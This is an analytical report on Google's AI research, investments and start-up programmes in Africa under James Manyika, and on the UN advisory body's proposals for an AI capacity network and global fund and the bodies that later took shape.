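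Africa's role in the flood forecasting research is less clear than its role in Open Buildings. The affiliations listed on the published paper include Google and European and American institutions, but no African one. In 2022 Google described the Accra team's part as adapting the company's existing flood systems to African conditions. In a September 2025 post for Google, Manyika gave the African teams more credit, writing that those in Ghana and Kenya were "leading" research such as flood forecasting. The 2022 description fits the paper better.

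### Reading chest X-rays in Zambia

The tuberculosis study began in November 2021, just before Manyika joined Google, and was published as *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited adults at three health centres in Lusaka who had symptoms of tuberculosis, lived with a tuberculosis patient or had just learned they had HIV. Each had a chest X-ray and gave sputum for laboratory tests to determine whether they had tuberculosis. The AI and ten radiologists in India then judged the X-rays without knowing the laboratory results. The AI's answers did not affect anyone's care.

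The main analysis covered 1,827 people, of whom 192 had tuberculosis. The researchers had chosen two settings for the AI in advance, one to catch more cases and one to behave like a radiologist.

| Reader | People with tuberculosis correctly flagged | People without it correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI, set to catch more cases | 87% | 70% |
| AI, balanced setting | 78% | 82% |
| Ten radiologists, average | 76% | 82% |
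| World Health Organization target | 90% | 70% |

In this group, with the first setting, the AI would catch about 21 more cases than an average radiologist and raise about 196 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile in a clinic that can afford the follow-up tests. The AI met the target among people without HIV. Among people with HIV, whose X-rays often look less typical, it caught only 82% of cases, while the radiologists caught 66%.

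Manyika seems to have had this study in mind when he told Ajay Banga, in the Google conversation of March 2025, that AI tools can diagnose tuberculosis "as accurately as expert doctors". The results at the balanced setting support that comparison. But "diagnose" overstates what the tool does, because it picks out people who need a laboratory test, and the radiologists themselves missed about a quarter of cases. The study also did not test whether patients got treatment sooner, which is the concern behind missed use.

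The study was set in Zambia, and the Centre for Infectious Disease Research in Zambia was a partner. Its laboratory did the testing that the comparison depends on. Google supplied the AI and the cloud storage for the images, and the only Google office listed among the affiliations is in California. The Zambian centre can also lead such work itself. In 2025 its researchers published a test of another company's tool on 1,890 X-rays from Lusaka (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*).

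### Where the billion dollars went

Manyika presents Google's spending in Africa as part of the answer to the AI divide. In October 2021, before Manyika joined the company, chief executive Sundar Pichai pledged that Google would invest $1 billion in Africa over five years. Manyika wrote in September 2025 that Google had already exceeded that amount. The Next Web's *Google says it has passed its $1bn Africa investment target* (2026) notes that the company did not give the final amount or a breakdown, and set no figure for the next five years.

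| Item | Sum | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 pledge | $1 billion | Mixed | Exceeded by September 2025, according to Google |
| Johannesburg cloud region | Not itemised | Commercial | Open since March 2025 |
| Four cable hubs | Undisclosed | Commercial | First location announced July 2026 |
| AI research and skills package | $37 million | Grants | Announced July 2025, partly older commitments |
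| Support for universities | Over $17 million | Funding, training, compute, access to models | Provided over four years to September 2025 |
| Further university support | $9 million | Not itemised | Planned in September 2025 for the next year |
| AI training for creators | Over $1 million | Grant | Announced July 2026 |
| Digital centre in Soweto | About $183,000 | Community programme | Promised July 2026 |

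Gajria (2022), in *Delivering on our $1 billion commitment in Africa*, listed a planned cloud region, the Equiano undersea cable, support for start-ups and $40 million in cash and services for non-profits. If that $40 million doesn't overlap with the $37 million package or the $17 million for universities, the three total $94 million, less than a tenth of the $1 billion pledge. Google may have made other grants, but most of the billion probably went into its own infrastructure, products and investments.

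Commercial infrastructure can still help people who never buy anything from Google. The Equiano cable runs down Africa's west coast, and the Umoja cable will link the continent to Australia. Google says its investments have brought 100 million Africans online for the first time, but does not explain the estimate in its post. The first cable hub, in South Africa's Eastern Cape, will also connect to India. That route is part of Google's $15 billion infrastructure plan for India, according to W.Media's *Google announces Digital Exchange Port connecting South Africa to India* (2026), so the hub serves a global network as well as African users.

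Forecasts of the economic benefits call for caution. In 2022 Google cited an estimate that the Johannesburg cloud region would add $2.1 billion to South Africa's GDP and support 40,000 jobs by 2030. In July 2026 Google Cloud (2026) put the figures at $90.6 billion and 314,900 jobs. The new dollar figure measures gross output, which counts sales between firms and is always larger than GDP, but that doesn't explain why the jobs estimate rose nearly eightfold.

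### Start-ups, students and lecturers

Manyika told the Johannesburg summit in July 2026 that Google had funded or trained more than 320 start-ups in 17 countries since 2018 (Gibson, 2026, *Google unveils new African investments*). Google puts the number for its main African accelerator at 106, so the larger figure probably includes other programmes. The accelerator's 2026 intake drew nearly 2,600 applications for 15 places (Aiyegbusi, 2026, *A scalable, real-world future*).

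The summit's main AI announcement was the Google Africa Applied AI Lab, a programme for founders at the Accra community centre. It is separate from the research laboratory and focuses instead on work, knowledge, software development, creativity and entertainment, with no separate theme for health or farming. Founders get advice from Google's researchers and early access to its models. Google takes no equity in return, but does not guarantee them any cash. The Rio Times' *Google Names 10 African AI Startups for Lab* (2026) reported in November that Google had picked ten start-ups from thousands of applicants in more than 45 countries.

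Early-stage funding for African start-ups is getting scarcer. They closed 179 deals worth between $100,000 and $1 million in the second half of 2025, but only 100 in the first half of 2026 (Vota, 2026, *Apply Now*). Google's Africa head, Alex Okosi, has said that African start-ups have embraced AI but investment has not kept pace (Abuya, 2026, *What Google's latest startup cohort says about AI in Africa*). The ten places in Accra are too few to fill that gap, and they may not come with funding.

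In September 2025, Google announced a free year of its paid AI plan for students in eight African countries. A year's access helps with coursework, but it also resembles an ordinary free trial. A programme that trains lecturers to teach advanced AI may last longer, because they can keep teaching it after the grant ends. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities* that the programme, which Google.org funds, began in South Africa in November 2026 with lecturers from five universities.

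### Dependence on Google

The worry is that Africa could gain AI services and skilled users while a foreign company keeps control of the technology those services run on. Start-ups in the Applied AI Lab must use Google's models in a material way, though Google Labs' *Google Africa AI Lab* says they may use others too. Ventures Platform, one of the investors involved, says in *AI won't just change African businesses, it will create entirely new markets* that the package also includes credits for Google's cloud. Once the credits run out, a start-up has to pay, and by then moving its product to another provider may be expensive.

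Governments can also come to depend on Google. The South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa officiate Google Cloud Summit and investment announcement* (2026) links Google's investments to the president's investment drive and to work on national AI policy. A government that needs a company's money and policy help may find the company harder to regulate.

Manyika said in Johannesburg that as much research as possible should be "led by Africans on the continent", and he pointed to Google's support for universities and its laboratories in Ghana and Kenya. The university grants are better evidence of African leadership than the laboratories, because universities can set their own research questions and keep their staff if Google leaves. Researchers at the laboratories may choose African problems, but Google can close or move their projects.

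Dependence also varies with what Google releases. Nearing and colleagues published a research version of their flood model, which takes about ten hours to train on a single graphics processor. The European weather centre that runs GloFAS has since built its own AI flood model, described in *AIFL* (2026), and uses Google's as a benchmark. An African university could do similar work, though it would probably run short of river measurements before computing power. It could not do this with Gemini, the model that the start-ups in Accra are getting early access to, because Google keeps it closed.

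## The UN advisory body and its proposals for capacity-building

A UN advisory body that Manyika helped to lead proposed a shared pool from which poorer countries would draw compute, data, models and training. This would give them an alternative to relying on one company for compute and models and having to accept its terms.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Manyika co-chaired it with Carme Artigas, Spain's first secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 people, including government advisers from Kenya and Brazil, academics from Senegal, South Africa and China, and executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. All served in a personal capacity, so Manyika did not formally speak for Google.

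*Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body's final report, makes seven recommendations (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024). Two of them, a capacity development network and a global fund for AI, address the AI divide most directly.

### Who was left out

The members checked which countries were party to seven international efforts to govern AI outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a statement by G7 ministers and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none.

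| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |

Only the G7 countries were party to all seven efforts, because the sample included one that was open only to them. The members also left out regional agreements, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. The count therefore shows that most of the Global South is outside the groups where mainly rich countries write AI principles, but it does not show that the Global South has no forum at all.

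The computing figures are starker but rest on weaker data. The members report that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country, and that only one African country had a machine in the top 300. They took this from a general ranking of supercomputers and concede in a footnote that most of those machines lack graphics processors and are of limited use for advanced AI. Brookings' estimate that Africa and Latin America together hold about 3% of AI compute is a better measure, and it also shows a large gap.

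### How the network and the fund would work

The network would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would contribute trainers, computing time and data. Public officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs would use them, and a small UN office would match requests to the centres' spare capacity. The members compared the idea to a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory whose machines many countries share.

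The fund would pay for what the centres could not supply. Governments, companies and charities would donate money, computing time, models, data or training. A board drawn from governments, business, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies would oversee the spending, partly through the network.

Suppose a team in Malawi wants to build a tool that advises farmers in Chichewa. The team has an open model and some recordings, but no graphics processors. Through the network, it could book time on a shared machine in the region, get help from a trainer, and test the tool in a sandbox, a controlled setting where mistakes do no harm. The fund would have helped buy the machine and pay for a clean set of farming data, which no company had a commercial reason to collect. The team would pay a modest fee towards running costs.

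The members aimed to put "a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum that every country could count on. They rejected equal compute because it was "unrealistic to promise access to compute that even the wealthiest countries" struggle to get. In one of their examples, a company in the Global South spent $70 million renting processors for a single three-month training run. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about 14 runs. The same money goes much further if teams adapt existing models and share machines that would otherwise stand idle.

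The members asked about 70 experts to rate 13 barriers that hold poorer countries back in AI. Poor technological and communications infrastructure came first, just ahead of lack of compute, and a lack of international governance and standards came last. Yet the fund's list of uses covers compute, data, models and testing tools, but not power lines or broadband. The members called basic infrastructure a prerequisite and supported calls for others to invest in it.

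### Missing data

Compute does not help with a language or disease if nobody has collected data on it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI called uncollected data "missing", to distinguish it from data that people misuse or leave unused. About half of the leading health data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. People without records of their births or payments may also be unable to get credit or government benefits.

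The advisory body's members linked the lack of linguistic and cultural diversity in training data to biased systems, and saw it as a lost chance for speakers of underrepresented languages to benefit from AI. They proposed a global data framework with shared definitions, standards for recording where data came from, and model contracts. The framework would not create new legal rights.

One tool the advisory body favoured is a data trust, in which people pool their data and trustees grant access on terms the contributors set. For African speech like WAXAL's, a trust could let a student in Kampala use the recordings free but charge a multinational, which the present open licence does not allow. A trust would need a legal framework and people to run it, and both are scarce in the places that lack data.

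### How far Manyika shaped the report

Manyika's influence is clearest in the report's economics. Its discussion of growth cites an article that he and the economist Michael Spence published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, the month the body began. The members took from it his usual argument that AI is a general-purpose technology. They also cited the study that best supports his hopes for levelling up, which looked at customer-support agents.

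The emphasis on capacity is harder to trace to him. Nearly all the requirements listed in his March 2024 article reappear in the report that September. But by March the body had been working for five months, so he may have taken the list from its discussions. He credits the body with the term "missed use", so he certainly took at least one idea from it.

Manyika ranked missed use higher than the UN advisory body did. The members treated it as one problem among many and did not include it in the 14 areas of risk on which they polled 348 experts. Damage to the information people rely on came top in that poll, with 78% concerned or very concerned.

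The UN also had its own reasons to emphasize capacity-building. The Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation had proposed an advisory body in 2020, and the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024, before the report came out. Amandeep Singh Gill has worked on this longer than Manyika. He helped lead the staff of an earlier UN panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and 2019, became the Secretary-General's technology envoy in 2022, and sat on the advisory body. He was still promoting its proposals in 2026.

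Some passages are hard to reconcile with Manyika's interests as a Google executive. The members worried about power concentrating in "a handful of technology companies" and preferred a future of many small and medium-sized models to one of ever larger models from fewer corporations. They also asked for decent working conditions for data labelers, whom Manyika's 2024 and 2025 articles on Africa do not discuss. His 2025 list of priorities is narrower than the one he published while the body was at work, and matches the report less closely.

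The report also reflects a majority consensus, and the advisory body's members did not have to endorse every point, so it cannot show who first proposed the network or the fund. Manyika probably strengthened the UN's existing emphasis on capacity-building and supplied some of the economic case for it.

### From a floor to a $3 billion target

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN member states asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, but did not create the fund. His July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, sorts countries into five tiers because countries that cannot attract lenders need different financing from those that can.

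| Tier | Typical situation | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no national plan | Own budget, charity, aid |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, early pilots | Own budget, charity, aid |
| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized national computing, some start-ups | Development banks mixed with charitable and private money |
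| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use, stable power and connections | Much the same, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | Trains its own large models | Private investors and lenders |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0, where its goal is a "minimum irreducible" capacity. This means enough skills, compute, data and models to run useful experiments, along with a national strategy and links to other countries. The plan does not specify how much compute that requires. A fixed minimum would lose value as the leading countries moved ahead, so the fund would have to keep raising it.

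The Secretary-General estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. If the fund split the money evenly among the 92 states the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get $11 million to $33 million, less than half the cost of the $70 million training run. That could pay for a small national centre and its staff, but not for a large model.

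Africa had already been promised far more through a $60 billion fund announced at a summit in Kigali a few months earlier. The Secretary-General noted that several such announcements were made without identifying the source of the money. The best argument for a global fund is that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing even if the African fund reached every country on the continent.

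One of his ideas for raising money is for large technology platforms to voluntarily contribute 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. Raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion or $6 trillion.

The plan cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. A $1 billion AI fund spread over four years would need $250 million a year. The ticket charge worked more like a tax, but the AI fund would rely on donations, so any platform could leave the scheme when its profits fell.

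Another option copies the bonds that finance vaccines. Donor governments make binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the money is available at once. The Secretary-General thought this could suit data centres. But processors go out of date within a few years, so donors might still be paying for machines that nobody uses. The method makes more sense for buildings, power supplies and training.

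In February 2026, Guterres asked for the upper figure, $3 billion, at the AI summit in New Delhi, as UN News reported in *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He called it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN India.

The fund still did not exist in July 2026. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, urged governments to establish the "proposed" fund. No donor seems to have announced a payment into it since. The UN does run a separate Digital Cooperation Fund, which has donors and, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), supports work on AI governance and digital public infrastructure.

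*AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in October that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were already starting their own AI initiative in five countries.

### The bodies that now exist

The network is further along than the fund. It launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Fudan hosts the Chinese centre that prepared the network alongside institutions from Senegal, India and elsewhere. The members have signed a framework, plan shared courses and want to widen access to open computing and data, but the framework does not yet give the team in Malawi any computing time. Fudan names 13 of the signatories, including Kenya, Ethiopia, Germany, Brazil and the African Union, but not the United States.

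The scientific panel that the advisory body recommended has also started work. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the South Centre (2026). In its first report, in July, the panel warned that poorer nations could be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

In November the panel turned to capacity-building, and the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises its findings. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, and that tools for specific tasks in health and farming already have documented benefits. This supports the choice to set a floor rather than aim for equal compute. The panel also confirmed the gaps in quality between languages and found that people can get around an AI system's safety protections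 more easily in some low-resource languages.

Another of the recommendations led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every UN member, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. The forum's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw growing agreement that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The second session will be in New York in May 2027. Manyika sits on a separate body, the AI for Good Global Commission.

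### Company interests, expertise and money

Manyika, a senior executive at Google, which sells cloud computing, co-chaired a body that wanted companies to donate computing time. The conflict of interest is plainer in the later financing plan, under which firms might offer cheap services "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Google's cloud credits for start-ups in Accra raise the same concern.

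Serving in a personal capacity does not remove that interest. A better reply is that only five of the 39 members worked for technology companies, going by the posts the UN lists, and that the report they agreed criticises the concentration of power in such firms. Excluding companies would also have excluded many of the people who know what training a model costs. The risk now lies in how the fund operates. The UN Secretary-General proposed that donors sit on a steering committee, that independent experts assess projects, and that contributions and decisions be recorded publicly. A rule allowing recipients to move their work to another provider would protect them more directly, but the plan does not contain one.

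Representation is also less useful to a government that has no officials with AI expertise. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Officials who cannot judge a company's safety tests can vote on rules about them but will struggle to improve those rules. The advisory body anticipated this by making the training of public officials one of the network's purposes. The UN has nonetheless set up the forum and the panel before finding money for the fund, so countries have gained representation before the capacity to use it. Had the UN waited, however, richer countries would have gone on writing the rules.

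The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the openness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder. An agreement that all 193 members can accept may require very little of the countries and companies with the most compute.

The fund depends on voluntary contributions, while the Secretary-General describes "growing fiscal pressures" across the international system. He argues that cutting back on AI now would be short-sighted, and that new capacity creates new markets. He also points to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and ties its payments to results.

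That precedent shows that a pooled fund can grow very large, but results are easier to define for disease because a health programme can count the patients it treats. The Secretary-General's suggested milestones for AI include training a set number of professionals and adopting a national strategy. A government could meet both without any clinic or farm using AI. In its November brief, the scientific panel warns that counts of compute, models and trainees are incomplete measures, which gives donors reason to ask for more than these milestones.
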